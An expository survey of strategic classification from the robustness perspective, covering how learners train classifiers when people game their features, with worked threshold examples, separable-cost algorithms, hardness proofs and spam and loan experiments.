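# Training classifiers for inputs that people have manipulated: the robustness perspective in strategic learning

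## What it means to train for manipulated inputs

Strategic classification is the branch of machine learning that deals with people who know how they will be classified and can change the features the classifier uses. A classifier here is a rule that takes a list of features (income, grades, the words in an email) and returns one of two labels, accept or reject. Someone fits the rule to past examples with known labels and then uses it on new ones. The usual theory of learning assumes that the new examples follow the same distribution as the old ones, but this is doubtful once the rule is public and acceptance is worth something. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that pupils' success at school correlates strongly with the number of books in their parents' house. Books are cheap, so parents who learn that a school counts them can buy many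 that nobody reads, and the count then becomes a poor predictor of success.

The learner is the party that trains and publishes the classifier, and the agent is the person it classifies. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) sorts the research by goal. Work from the robustness perspective takes the learner's side. It assumes that agents always try to game the classifier and looks for the classifier that is most accurate despite this. Work on fairness studies how such classifiers affect different groups, and work on improvement and causality allows for changes that make people better candidates. The label "robustness perspective" was already in use in 2022, when the NeurIPS tutorial *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* listed it alongside fairness, improvement and performativity, the last of which covers work that seeks a stable classifier.

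"Gaming" here means changing one's features without changing one's true label. The label, such as whether an applicant would repay a loan, is determined by the features she had before she reacted to the rule. In Podimata's example, an applicant who takes out more credit cards may raise her credit score, but she is no more likely to repay. The assumption covers slightly more than cheating. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) lets the true label depend on both a person's present features and her ability to change them, so a student who would study hard if admission required it counts as a good student from the start. Changes that do alter the label need a different objective, which a later section covers.

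### The learner moves first

The interaction runs in a fixed order. Nature draws an agent with original input x. The learner, who has not seen x, commits to a classifier h and announces it. The agent looks at h and at her own features, picks a manipulated input x̂(h), and presents that in place of x. She picks it by weighing what acceptance brings her against what the change costs:

x̂(h) = the input x′ that maximises value(x′; h) − cost(x, x′)

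This is her best response to h. In much of the literature the value is a fixed amount if h accepts x′ and zero otherwise, though in some papers it rises continuously with a score. The cost is usually a distance between x and x′. The other common choice is a "separable" cost, roughly the difference between a term that depends only on x′ and a term that depends only on x.

When acceptance has a fixed value, an agent whom h already accepts stays where she is. An agent whom h rejects moves to the lowest-cost input that h accepts, provided the cost is below the value of acceptance. Otherwise she also stays, because no move would leave her better off. Her reach is the set of inputs she can move to for less than acceptance is worth. Hardt and colleagues assume that an indifferent agent stays put. Their labels are −1 and +1, so acceptance is worth 2 and agents will accept any cost below 2. Such constants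 differ from paper to paper, but the choice doesn't affect the argument.

Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player publicly commits to a move and the other then responds. The learner can work out the response to each rule before choosing one, but she cannot revise the rule after seeing the response. Hardt and colleagues justify publishing the rule on the grounds that secrecy is a poor defence, since details leak and outsiders can infer a rule from its decisions, and that regulation sometimes demands transparency. Assuming that agents know the rule fully is still pessimistic, and Podimata remarks that they seldom do in practice. The learner knows what agents value and what they must give up to make each change, but when she makes a decision she sees only the manipulated input and cannot work backwards to the original.

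The objective can now go on one line. Write H for the hypothesis class, the set of classifiers from which the learner may choose, y for the true label of x, and ℓ for a loss that is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. The robustness perspective, as Podimata states it, seeks

the h in H that minimises E[ ℓ( y, h( x̂(h) ) ) ]

where E is the average over the population. The label comes from the original input and the prediction from the manipulated one. This average is the strategic loss of h, the share of people about whom the rule is wrong after they have responded to it. Hardt and colleagues call the best accuracy that any classifier could achieve under this standard the strategic maximum. It can be well short of 100%, and a learning algorithm should answer for its distance from that maximum and not for its distance from perfection.

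### Three losses and one threshold

A learner might minimise any of three quantities, and they are easy to confuse:

- the loss on original inputs, E[ ℓ( y, h(x) ) ], which treats the training examples as if nobody will react;
- the loss on data from an earlier rule g, E[ ℓ( y, h( x̂(g) ) ) ], which uses inputs that people manipulated in response to g;
- the strategic loss, E[ ℓ( y, h( x̂(h) ) ) ].

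In both the loss on original inputs and the loss on data from an earlier rule g, the examples stay fixed while the learner tries different classifiers h. The data from g contains manipulation, but that manipulation doesn't change with h. In the strategic loss, h appears twice because it determines both how people change their inputs and how the changed inputs are classified. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (Levanon and Rosenfeld, 2021) calls this a "dual role". Each candidate h therefore has its own data distribution. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which presents a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict, writes that distribution as a function of the deployed model. Ordinary supervised learning is the special case where the function is constant, and strategic classification is another special case.

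For example, suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, everyone at 0.6 or above is qualified, and each agent can shift her score by up to 0.1. The learner picks a threshold and accepts every score at or above it.

A threshold of 0.6 makes no mistakes on original inputs. Once it is public, the tenth of the population between 0.5 and 0.6, all unqualified, moves up to 0.6 and is accepted. On original inputs, a threshold of 0.7 wrongly rejects the qualified tenth between 0.6 and 0.7. But each of those people can reach 0.7 and nobody below 0.6 can, so it makes no mistakes on manipulated inputs. For any threshold t between 0.1 and 1, the loss on original inputs is |t − 0.6| and the strategic loss is |t − 0.7|.

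Suppose the learner has run the 0.6 threshold for a year and has records of the scores people presented, together with their true labels. The records contain nobody between 0.5 and 0.6, and a cluster of unqualified people at exactly 0.6. On these records, raising the threshold to 0.61 would reject the whole cluster and lose only the qualified people between 0.6 and 0.61, who make up 1% of the population. But once the learner publishes the new threshold, the agents between 0.51 and 0.6 move to 0.61 instead.

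| Threshold | Loss on original inputs | Loss on data gathered under 0.6 | Strategic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.61 | 1% | 1% | 9% |
| 0.70 | 10% | 10% | 0% |

Data gathered under the best rule can also mislead. When the threshold is 0.7, the qualified people between 0.6 and 0.7 move to 0.7 and everyone else stays where they are. Every threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 then fits the data perfectly, although their strategic losses fall from 10% at 0.6 to zero at 0.7. For this reason, Perdomo and colleagues distinguish stable models from optimal ones. A stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data that results from its own use. An optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data that results from that model's use. Neither property implies the other. The section on neural networks covers whether repeated retraining settles on a useful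 model.

Standard practice is empirical risk minimisation (standard ERM), which minimises the average loss on the original inputs in a training sample. In the threshold example, this lowers accuracy by ten percentage points. *Incentive-Aware PAC Learning* (Zhang and Conitzer, 2021) shows that the loss of accuracy can be far larger. Suppose there are three possible inputs, a, b and c. Half the population is at a and unqualified, and the other half is at b and qualified. People at a can pass themselves off as b, and people at b can pass themselves off as c. Standard ERM will return a classifier that rejects a and accepts b, with zero training loss. On deployment, everyone at a presents b and is accepted, so the classifier is wrong about half the population. A classifier that accepts only c would be right about everyone, because people at b can present c and people at a cannot. More data doesn't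 help standard ERM find this classifier, because nobody starts at c and so the label it assigns to c has no effect on the training loss.

To account for manipulation, the learner moves each training example to its best response to a candidate classifier before scoring that classifier, and recomputes these responses for every candidate. Levanon and Rosenfeld call this strategic empirical risk minimisation (strategic ERM). Zhang and Conitzer call the same idea incentive-aware ERM, and point out that for a fixed classifier, the average strategic loss on a random sample equals the population's strategic loss in expectation. According to *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026), building an idealised best response into the training loss is still the most common approach in the field.

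Strategic ERM needs original inputs, and most of the theory assumes that the training sample consists of them. The assumption is sensible where the examples predate the rule or come from people with nothing at stake. Cohen and colleagues describe another way to get original inputs, which is to accept everyone or reject everyone for a while. Neither policy gives people a reason to change their inputs, so they present the original ones. Lending to every applicant for a month may be expensive for a bank, but the method shows that the assumption can be met when training comes before deployment.

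### Agents who want acceptance, not error

Readers who know about adversarial examples, the small perturbations that make an image classifier take a panda for a gibbon, will find the objective familiar. Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries With Incentives*, set the two problems side by side. Adversarial training minimises

E[ the largest value of ℓ( y, h(x′) ) over all x′ within reach of x ]

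so for every input an opponent chooses the change that does most damage to accuracy. That makes a zero-sum game. The agents of strategic classification only want to get in. An unqualified agent's success is the learner's mistake, and to that extent she behaves like an adversary. A qualified agent wants the very decision that the learner wants to make about her. If she moves and gets accepted, the loss is 0, while an unqualified agent who does the same adds a loss of 1, as *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) spells out in its definition of strategic loss. Moves by qualified agents thus do no harm to accuracy. (They do cost the people who make them, and the objective ignores that cost.)

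Suppose the agents in the threshold example were adversaries. With a threshold of 0.6, the unqualified people between 0.5 and 0.6 would move up as before, and the qualified people between 0.6 and 0.7 would move down to get themselves rejected, for an adversarial loss of 20%. With a threshold of 0.7, no unqualified people would be accepted, but the qualified people between 0.6 and 0.8 would be rejected, which is also 20%. The adversarial loss is the same for every threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 and higher outside that range. A learner who trained against adversaries would therefore have no reason to prefer 0.7 to 0.5, even though the strategic loss against agents who want acceptance is zero at 0.7 and 20% at 0.5.

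Training against an overly pessimistic model of the opponent also lowers accuracy in larger systems. Ehrenberg and colleagues trained an image network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of pictures in ten classes, to withstand worst-case attacks. It classified 79.8% of untouched pictures correctly, compared with 93.1% for an ordinarily trained network. The training assumed much harsher attacks than those of opponents who each wanted one particular wrong label for each class. The network's accuracy averaged 69.9% against these opponents, compared with 45.5% under worst-case attack.

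*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2020) covers both strategic and adversarial classification with one model, in which each agent has a number r for how strongly she wants a positive label. If r is 0 for everyone, nobody manipulates their input and the problem is ordinary classification. If r is 1 for everyone, the problem is strategic classification as described here. If r can be 1 or −1, so that an agent may want the opposite of her true label, the problem is adversarial classification. The model also allows a mix of preferences. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, some people wanted to qualify for a test, while others wanted not to because they feared losing income.

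The field grew out of work on adversaries. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled spam filtering as a game in which a spammer alters features of his messages, at some loss to himself, and the filter's designer anticipates the alterations. Only malicious messages could change. The paper also explains that existing methods for "concept drift", data that changes over time, were inadequate because they don't allow the data to change as a function of the classifier. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, had the learner commit to a classifier first and the email sender respond to it. They argued against the worst-case view because a fraudster's profit is not simply the reverse of an email provider's goal. Hardt and colleagues then moved from spammers to applicants in general, including qualified ones.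 They noted that zero-sum models suit such cases badly, since both sides should be pleased when a good college admits a good student. Brückner and Scheffer had defined the game's solution on the sample. Hardt and colleagues defined it on the whole population, so they had to ask how well a rule trained on a sample would do on people outside it.

### The induced classifier

Zhang and Conitzer answer that question with a device that much later work has adopted. Follow an agent from her original input to the final decision and forget the step in between. The result is a map from x to accept or reject, and this map is itself a classifier. Call it the induced classifier of h (some papers say "effective") and write it ĥ:

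ĥ(x) = h( x̂(h) )

When acceptance has a fixed value, ĥ accepts x exactly when h accepts at least one input within reach of x. Zhang and Conitzer observe that for yes-or-no decisions costs matter in no other way: a change is either worth making or it isn't. Now substitute ĥ into the strategic loss:

probability that h( x̂(h) ) ≠ y = probability that ĥ(x) ≠ y

The right-hand side is the ordinary loss of ĥ on the original inputs. This step only changes the notation, and it is valid because the label y depends on the original input x, not on what the agent does. If manipulation changed the label, the right-hand side would no longer be an ordinary loss computed with the training labels.

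Let Ĥ be the induced class, the set of all ĥ for h in H. Training for manipulated inputs over H is the same problem as ordinary training over Ĥ with untouched data, because the population experiences ĥ when the learner publishes h. In the threshold example, "accept from 0.7" induces "accept from 0.6", which is why 0.7 was the right rule to publish. Each threshold t induces the threshold t − 0.1, so the induced class also consists of thresholds. Similarly, linear classifiers in many dimensions induce linear classifiers when cost is straight-line distance. *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* (Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld, 2025) explains that the boundary in this case shifts by α, the radius of the reach, and keeps its shape.

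Manipulation does not preserve other classes as neatly. Agents move only towards acceptance, so ĥ accepts everything that h accepts and usually more. Suppose the learner wants to admit only people whose original scores are between 0.40 and 0.45. If agents can shift their scores by up to 0.1, she cannot do this, because accepting even the single score 0.42 lets in everyone from 0.32 to 0.52.

### Expressing, learning, computing

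The error of a deployed rule has three possible sources. Even the best classifier in Ĥ may be wrong about some people, a different classifier may do best on the training sample, and the algorithm may fail to find that one. Each case that follows therefore raises the questions of what the induced class can express, how many examples are needed to learn it, and how hard the minimisation is.

**Expressing.** If the reach in the threshold example rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the learner would need a threshold of 1.1 to keep out everyone below 0.6, and no such score exists. The highest available threshold, a perfect score of 1, lets in everyone from 0.5 up and is wrong about a tenth of the population. No other classifier does better. Whichever score between 0 and 1 a classifier accepts, the unqualified people who can reach it make up at least a tenth of the population, and a classifier that rejects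 everybody is wrong about the qualified 40%. More data, more computing power or a larger hypothesis class would not reduce the error below 10%. It is unusual that a larger class doesn't help, because in ordinary learning a rich enough class can represent any rule.

PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct", is the standard account of how many examples a learner needs. The learner chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. The sample must be large enough that, for any population, the learned classifier's loss is within ε of the lowest loss in the class with probability at least 1 − δ. "Approximately" refers to ε, and "probably" refers to δ, which allows for an unlucky sample.

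The required number depends on how flexible the class is, as measured by its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. The VC dimension is the largest number d for which some set of d points can be labeled by the class in all 2^d patterns of accept and reject. Thresholds on a line have VC dimension 1, because a threshold can accept or reject any single score, but no threshold can accept the lower of two scores and reject the higher. Intervals have VC dimension 2, because an interval can pick out any subset of two points, but it cannot accept the outer two of three points and reject the middle one. If a class can fit any pattern of labels on a large set of points, we learn little from a good fit, because the class would have fitted random labels just as well.

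For a class of VC dimension d, standard ERM succeeds with a sample whose size is of the order of

( d + log(1/δ) ) / ε²

and up to a constant factor no method can manage with fewer. Halving the tolerance therefore takes about four times the data, while a much smaller δ costs little. If some classifier in the class is perfect, ε² improves to ε for the best learning methods. A class with infinite VC dimension is not PAC learnable at all.

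Since strategic loss over H is ordinary loss over Ĥ, Zhang and Conitzer can reuse the sample bound, with d now the VC dimension of Ĥ. For thresholds, the induced class is again a class of thresholds, so the bound stays the same. In general, the VC dimension of Ĥ can be higher or lower than that of H. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld describe classes whose VC dimension drops from infinity to 0 once agents respond, and Filmus, Moran and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability*, construct one where it rises from 1 to infinity. A learner who checked only the VC dimension of H could therefore badly misjudge how much data she needed.

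A large enough sample guarantees that the classifier with the lowest average strategic loss is a good one, but the learner still has to find it. This is easy for thresholds. The loss on the sample changes only when t − 0.1 passes one of the n training scores, so the learner can sort the scores and try n + 1 candidates. With many features there is no such short list, and evaluating each candidate involves a second optimisation problem, because every agent chooses her own best response. A tiny change in h can also tip an agent from staying to moving, which makes the loss jump and so makes it harder to minimise by following its slope. Brückner and Scheffer point out that two-level problems of this kind are NP-hard even when every part of them is linear, so no efficient method can solve them all unless P equals NP. The difficulty depends heavily on the cost function. Hardt and colleagues prove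 that finding a near-optimal classifier is NP-hard for general costs, but for separable costs they give an efficient algorithm that works even when the ordinary learning problem, without any manipulation, is intractable.

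## Separable costs: a spam filter that needs only one threshold

The efficient algorithm of Hardt and colleagues depends on an assumption about what it costs to change one's features. Take the school that counts books. A family with 50 books that wants to look like a family with 100 must pay for 50 more, and it doesn't matter how the family came by the first 50. More generally, suppose every input x has a price g(x). Moving to a dearer input costs the difference, and moving to a cheaper one costs nothing:

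c(x, x′) = max( 0, g(x′) − g(x) )

A spammer's cost of changing a message is the revenue he loses. A message without its malware link earns him less, so g is high for harmless messages and low for the ones he would most like to send. He loses money by removing the link but can put it back for free.

Hardt and colleagues call a cost separable if it has the slightly more general form

c(x, x′) = max( 0, c2(x′) − c1(x) )

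where c1 prices the starting point, c2 prices the destination, and every value that c1 takes is also a value of c2. This last condition gives every agent at least one free option. An important special case is the linear cost. Each feature has a price per unit, the agent pays for increases and gets refunds for decreases, and the total cannot fall below zero.

The refunds are the model's weak point. Sundaram and colleagues show that under a separable cost, for any two inputs, moving in at least one direction has zero cost, which they find unrealistic. A student with 80 in mathematics and 95 in literature would have to work to present the reverse, and so would a student who started with the reverse marks, but a separable cost lets at least one of them make the change without any effort.

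### Why one threshold is enough

Acceptance is again worth 2. Take any classifier h, however complicated. An agent at x ends up accepted exactly when h accepts some input x′ that costs her less than 2, which means

c2(x′) < c1(x) + 2

(The maximum with zero drops out, because a free move also costs less than 2.) If any accepted input satisfies this inequality, then the accepted input with the lowest c2 does too. Write s for that lowest value. The agent gets in exactly when

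c1(x) > s − 2

This condition depends on h only through the number s. The learner can therefore discard h and publish the rule "accept x′ when c2(x′) is at least s". The lowest value of c2 among accepted inputs is still s, so the new rule accepts exactly the same people as h did.

Suppose a spam filter is a large neural network, and the lowest price of any message it lets through is 3. A sender can afford to send that message if and only if their original message has a price above 1. A filter that lets through every message with a price of at least 3 would have the same effect, so any finer distinctions the network draws don't change any sender's outcome.

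The set of induced classifiers, Ĥ, contains only thresholds on c1, even if H is the set of all classifiers. Its VC dimension is 1, and Sundaram and colleagues show that it is at most 2 when agents differ in how much they want either label. With a linear cost, the cost coefficients alone determine the orientation of the decision boundary, and the training data determine only its position.

### Learning the threshold

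The algorithm takes m labeled examples of original inputs and a description of the cost.

1. For each example x_i, find the highest value of c2 that the agent can reach, which is the largest one between c1(x_i) and c1(x_i) + 2. Call it s_i.
2. Add the candidate s = ∞, which stands for rejecting everyone.
3. For each of these m + 1 candidates, predict that the agents with c1(x_i) > s − 2 will get in, and count how many predictions disagree with the true labels.
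4. Publish the threshold on c2 with the fewest mistakes.

As with thresholds on a single score, no other candidate needs checking, but here this short list is enough for strategic ERM over all possible classifiers.

Hardt and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, the accuracy of the published rule is within ε of the strategic maximum if

2√( ln(m+1) / m ) + √( ln(2/δ) / 8m ) ≤ ε/8

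For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 400,000 examples. The constants are larger than necessary. The induced class has VC dimension 1, so the standard bound is a constant times 400 examples.

The formula contains no term for the complexity of the true labels. Ordinary PAC learning has to restrict something, because no learner can match an arbitrary pattern of labels from a limited sample. Here the learner only has to match the best threshold on c1, so the labels may follow any pattern fixed before the sample is drawn. Hardt and colleagues call this their non-uniform result.

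The uniform result covers a learner who wants to use the same sample for many targets. A school board might collect data to predict academic success and later use it to recruit for the basketball team. The sample must then be representative for every target in some class T at once, which is impossible if T is too rich. Suppose T contains every possible labeling of a large population. Whatever sample the board draws, T includes a target under which everyone in the sample is unqualified and everyone outside it is qualified. The algorithm would reject everybody, although accepting everybody would have been almost perfect. The uniform guarantee therefore adds the Rademacher complexity of T, which measures how closely the functions in T can fit random labels, to the left-hand side of the condition. If T has finite VC dimension, this term shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.

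T must be statistically learnable, but it can be computationally hard to learn. For some classes, a modest sample determines a good classifier, yet no known method finds it in a reasonable time. The algorithm avoids this difficulty because it never searches T. It only counts how often each of m + 1 thresholds disagrees with the labels. Hardt and colleagues attribute this to the agents, whose changes "smooth out" the intractability. One could also say that gaming destroys the fine pattern that would have been hard to find, so the learner is no longer expected to find it.

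### Near-optimal can mean 60%

Suppose a school wants to admit children whose parents read with them. It knows how many books each family owns, and its form has a box for "we read together". Before the school announces a rule, families fill in the form honestly. Admission is worth 2 to a family, buying a full set of books costs 3, and ticking the box is free.

| Family | Price g | Share of applicants | Qualified |
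|---|---|---|---|
| No books, box ticked | 0 | 20% | yes |
| No books, box empty | 0 | 30% | no |
| Books, box ticked | 3 | 30% | yes |
| Books, box empty | 3 | 20% | no |

On the original forms, "accept if the box is ticked" classifies every applicant correctly. Once the school publishes that rule, every family ticks the box and accuracy falls to 50%. The algorithm considers thresholds of 0, 3 and ∞. A threshold of 0 accepts everyone and a threshold of ∞ rejects everyone, and each classifies half the applicants correctly. A threshold of 3 admits only the families that already own books, and it classifies 60% of applicants correctly. That is the strategic maximum, 40 points below the accuracy possible with the same features when nobody games them. If the four groups were equal in size, the maximum would be 50%, and rejecting every applicant would be optimal.

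Now suppose the school asks for evidence of reading, and that producing it falsely costs 2.5. If the cost is still separable, a ticked box adds 2.5 to a family's price, so the four prices are 2.5, 0, 5.5 and 3. The best threshold is right about 80% of families. It cannot do better because a family with books and an empty box, at 3, can move to no books and a ticked box, at 2.5, at no cost. In reality, giving away books is unlikely to offset the cost of false evidence. If each change had its own cost, a false tick would cost every family more than admission is worth, and "accept if the box is ticked" would again be right about everyone. The whole 20% error comes from assuming separability, and a learner who relied on the theorem would have no sign that a perfect rule existed.

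### Several ways to cheat

Many cost functions that are not separable are the minimum of several separable ones. A spammer might have k ways to disguise a message, each with its own separable cost, and use the one with the lowest cost. The argument for a single threshold carries over to k thresholds. The learner can restrict herself to rules that accept an input only if it clears all k thresholds, and an agent is accepted if at least one of the k ways gets her to an accepted input at a cost below 2.

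The algorithm now has to try every combination of thresholds, so its running time grows like m^k. With 1,000 examples and three ways to cheat, there are about a billion combinations. The number of examples needed grows much more slowly, roughly in proportion to k.

On a finite set of n inputs, every cost function is a minimum of separable ones, but it may require up to n² of them. Far fewer are enough if a small set of landmark inputs lies close to all the others. Hardt and colleagues suspect that the exponential running time is unavoidable, but leave the question open.

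A similar exponent appears when groups of people face different costs. In *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification*, Diana, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and Vakilian (2024) look for the classifier with the smallest error on its worst-served group. If each of G groups has its own separable cost, and the costs are compatible (one group's cost might be twice another's for the same change), G thresholds are enough. Their algorithm runs in time on the order of n^G for n examples.

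### Why general costs are hard

Hardt and colleagues' NP-hardness proof holds even if the cost is a metric, meaning it is the same in both directions and a detour never has a lower cost than the direct route. The proof also holds if the learner knows the true label of every member of the population, so the difficulty is computational and doesn't come from a shortage of data.

The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a population of agents. A 3SAT puzzle is a list of m clauses, each of which offers three conditions such as "A is true" or "B is false". The task is to satisfy at least one condition in every clause without contradiction. In the constructed population every change costs either 1.5, which is worth paying for acceptance, or 2.5, which is not. The agents are as follows:

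- For every pair of clauses there is a group of 2K qualified agents, where K is a large number. A huge crowd of unqualified agents can imitate all of these groups, so the learner can't afford to accept the qualified agents where they stand.
- For every condition in every clause there is a group of K(m − 1 − 1/m) unqualified agents.
- For every two compatible conditions from different clauses there is a meeting point, with a single agent on it. The qualified group for those two clauses can reach it, and so can the two unqualified groups for the conditions.

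The learner can let qualified agents in only by accepting meeting points, and each meeting point also lets in unqualified agents. But an unqualified group counts against the learner only once, however many accepted meeting points it can reach, so it helps the learner to reuse the same few conditions.

With three clauses, there are three pairs and 6K qualified agents to gain. Each unqualified group has 5K/3 members. If one condition from each clause serves for all three pairs, the learner admits three unqualified groups, or 5K agents, for a net gain of about K. If she needs a fourth group, she admits 6⅔K unqualified agents and would do better to reject everyone. A solution to the puzzle is exactly a set of three mutually compatible conditions, one from each clause. So a fast method for finding the best rule would also be a fast method for solving 3SAT, which is NP-hard.

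The theorem rules out efficient methods that come within 1/|X|^η of the optimum, where |X| is the size of the population and η is any positive constant. This margin shrinks as the population grows, so the theorem does not rule out an efficient method that always comes within, say, five percentage points of the optimum.

A practical response to NP-hardness is local search, in which the learner starts with some rule and changes its decision on one input at a time for as long as accuracy improves. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is not guaranteed to be fast in general either. Even finding a rule that no single change can improve is PLS-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a family of local search problems with no known efficient method. The result also holds for metric costs and known labels.

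### Review spam on Apontador

Hardt and colleagues tested their algorithm on data from Apontador, a Brazilian site where users post short tips about places. Costa, Merschmann and colleagues (2014) had studied spam on the site in *Pollution, bad-mouthing, and local marketing*, using tips that Apontador had labeled. The data contain 7,076 tips, half of them spam. Hardt and colleagues kept the 15 of the 60 features that best separated spam from other tips, and rescaled each to a standard deviation of 1.

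They then assigned a linear cost by hand. Seven features, including the numbers of URLs, phone numbers and email addresses, cost 1 per unit to reduce, because a spammer who removes his contact details loses business. Four, including the number of followers, cost 1 per unit to increase. The other four, such as the number of words, cost only 0.1 per unit to increase. Hardt and colleagues describe the values as "rather arbitrary".

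Hardt and colleagues compared their algorithm with a linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier that does not account for gaming. Under a purely linear cost the SVM would have failed, because, as Levanon and Rosenfeld explain, every agent can gain acceptance for free unless a linear rule points in exactly the direction of the price vector. To make the comparison fairer, Hardt and colleagues gave their own algorithm the wrong cost. The simulated spammers faced a mixture of the linear cost and squared distance, with a weight of 10% or 30% on the squared distance, while the algorithm assumed a purely linear cost with randomly altered prices. They also varied how far agents were willing to move, up to about three standard deviations.

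Their algorithm beat the SVM even with little gaming and with substantial errors in the assumed prices. But neither method was very accurate. Both stayed below 70% in the test that fixed gaming at one unit and steadily increased the error in the assumed prices.

Levanon and Rosenfeld later repeated the experiment and found the algorithm more fragile. A standard model classified about 81% of the tips correctly without gaming and about 54% with it, on data where guessing gives 50%. When the true cost was almost linear, the algorithm of Hardt and colleagues reached about 69%. Its assumption was then nearly correct, so this is probably close to the strategic maximum for such costs, some 12 points below the accuracy without gaming. The algorithm's accuracy soon dropped to 50% as the weight on squared distance increased. Levanon and Rosenfeld's own method, which can train on the true mixed cost,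 reached about 80% once that weight was at least 20%. It had the advantage of knowing the true cost, and a later section covers learners who don't.

Because the direction of the boundary comes entirely from the assumed prices, an error in them can't be corrected by more data. Hardt and colleagues suggest a hybrid that brings some of the data back in. They take the SVM's weights β and the assumed prices α′, and run their algorithm with the price vector

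(1 − γ)α′ + γβ

Setting γ to 0 gives the original algorithm, and setting it to 1 keeps the SVM's direction and moves only the threshold. They tested both extremes and three mixtures, and found that the mixtures were often more accurate than either extreme over a wide range of gaming levels.

All of these tests simulate agents who know the published rule. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) drops that assumption, using 20,222 loan applications from the lending site Prosper and giving the algorithm the applicants' separable cost function. A simple linear classifier labeled about 84% of the applications correctly when nobody changed anything. The algorithm of Hardt and colleagues came close to that accuracy when applicants knew the rule and responded to it. When each applicant had to guess the rule from a few earlier decisions, its accuracy was about 9 points lower, and it was still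 about 4 points lower when each had seen 4,096 decisions. The algorithm had raised the threshold to allow for qualified applicants moving up to meet it, but many of them moved in the wrong direction or not far enough.

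## Linear classifiers when changing features costs distance

Under a separable cost, people can trade one feature for another and get a refund. Most of the field assumes instead that the cost of a change is the distance between the old features and the new ones. Every change then costs something, and reversing it costs just as much. The classifiers in this work are usually linear. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and accepts everyone whose total reaches a bar b:

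accept x when w·x ≥ b

With two features the boundary between acceptance and rejection is a straight line.

### The shortest way in

Suppose the squares of the weights add up to 1. (The learner can always arrange this by rescaling the weights and the bar together.) An agent whose score falls short by b − w·x wants to make up the difference as cheaply as she can. If she changes her features by a vector v, her score rises by w·v. That is never more than the length of v, and it equals the length only when v points in the same direction as w. So her cheapest way in is to walk straight at the boundary, at right angles to it:

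x̂ = x + (b − w·x) w

Mathematicians call this the projection of x onto the boundary. She makes the move if the distance b − w·x is within her reach α. An agent at exactly that distance is indifferent, and Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld assume that she moves. The agents who end up accepted are therefore those with

w·x ≥ b − α

The induced boundary is the same line, moved back by α.

For example, let the weights be (0.6, 0.8), the bar 1.0 and the reach 0.4. An applicant at (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, which is 0.3 short. She adds 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 to her first feature and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 to her second, presents (0.68, 0.74), and scores exactly 1.0. This moves her a distance of 0.3. She could also have been accepted by raising only her second feature, but she would have had to raise it by 0.375. Raising only the first would have taken 0.5, which is farther than the 0.4 she is willing to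 move to be accepted.

Now the learner raises the bar to 1.4. The applicant is 0.7 short and stays where she is. Someone at (1.0, 0.5), who scores 1.0, can just reach the new bar by moving to (1.24, 0.82). The learner now admits exactly the people whose original score was at least 1.0, as it intended.

Every linear rule is thus the induced version of another linear rule, and the induced class is again the linear class. The strategic loss of a rule with bar b + α equals the ordinary loss of the rule with the same weights and bar b. A learner can therefore run standard ERM on the original inputs, keep the weights, and add α to the bar. No orientation of the boundary is easier to game than another under straight-line distance, so the learner can choose the orientation from the data, whereas the linear cost of the previous section fixed it.

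Using a different distance changes the size of the shift. If the cost is the sum of the changes to each feature, the applicant at (0.5, 0.5) should put all her effort into the feature with the larger weight. Each unit of effort then adds 0.8 points to her score, so the shift is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and the learner should raise the threshold to 1.32. In general, the shift is α times the most points that one unit of cost can add. If a feature can be changed at no cost, any rule that gives it weight accepts everyone, so the learner has to leave it out.

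The correction works only if the threshold can be raised far enough, which may not be possible when the score has a maximum. It also requires knowing how far people can change their features, and that distance must be the same for everyone.

### Agents who want acceptance to different degrees

In Sundaram and colleagues' model, an agent's reach depends on r, the agent's preference for a positive label, and r can be negative. The learner knows r for the training examples but not for the people classified later.

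Scale the weights so that a unit of cost buys at most one point. An agent with positive r gets in if she is no more than r short of the bar. An agent with negative r gets herself rejected if she can, so she remains accepted only if her score clears the bar by |r|. One condition covers both:

w·x + r ≥ b

Preferences therefore act like an extra feature whose weight the learner cannot choose. They can make a population that was easy to classify impossible to separate. Suppose applicants have a single score, with a qualified applicant at 1.0 with r = 0.1 and an unqualified one at 0.8 with r = 0.4. The qualified applicant can reach any threshold up to 1.1 and the unqualified one any threshold up to 1.2, so no threshold admits only the qualified applicant.

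Sundaram and colleagues define the strategic VC dimension to measure how much data such problems need. It is the VC dimension of the induced class when r counts as part of an agent's input, and it replaces d in the usual sample bound.

For linear rules with k features, the strategic VC dimension is at most k + 1, which is the ordinary VC dimension. Preferences are an extra input, but the learner still adjusts only k weights and one threshold. Each independent direction in which features can be changed at no cost lowers this bound by one.

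The bound of 2 for separable costs assumes that every agent prefers one label to the other, and its proof is short. Each agent can move to any input whose cost is below her limit, so of any two agents, one can reach every input the other can. Among any three agents, at least two want the same label. Of those two, the one with the higher limit gets that label whenever the other does, so no classifier can give the three agents every possible combination of labels.

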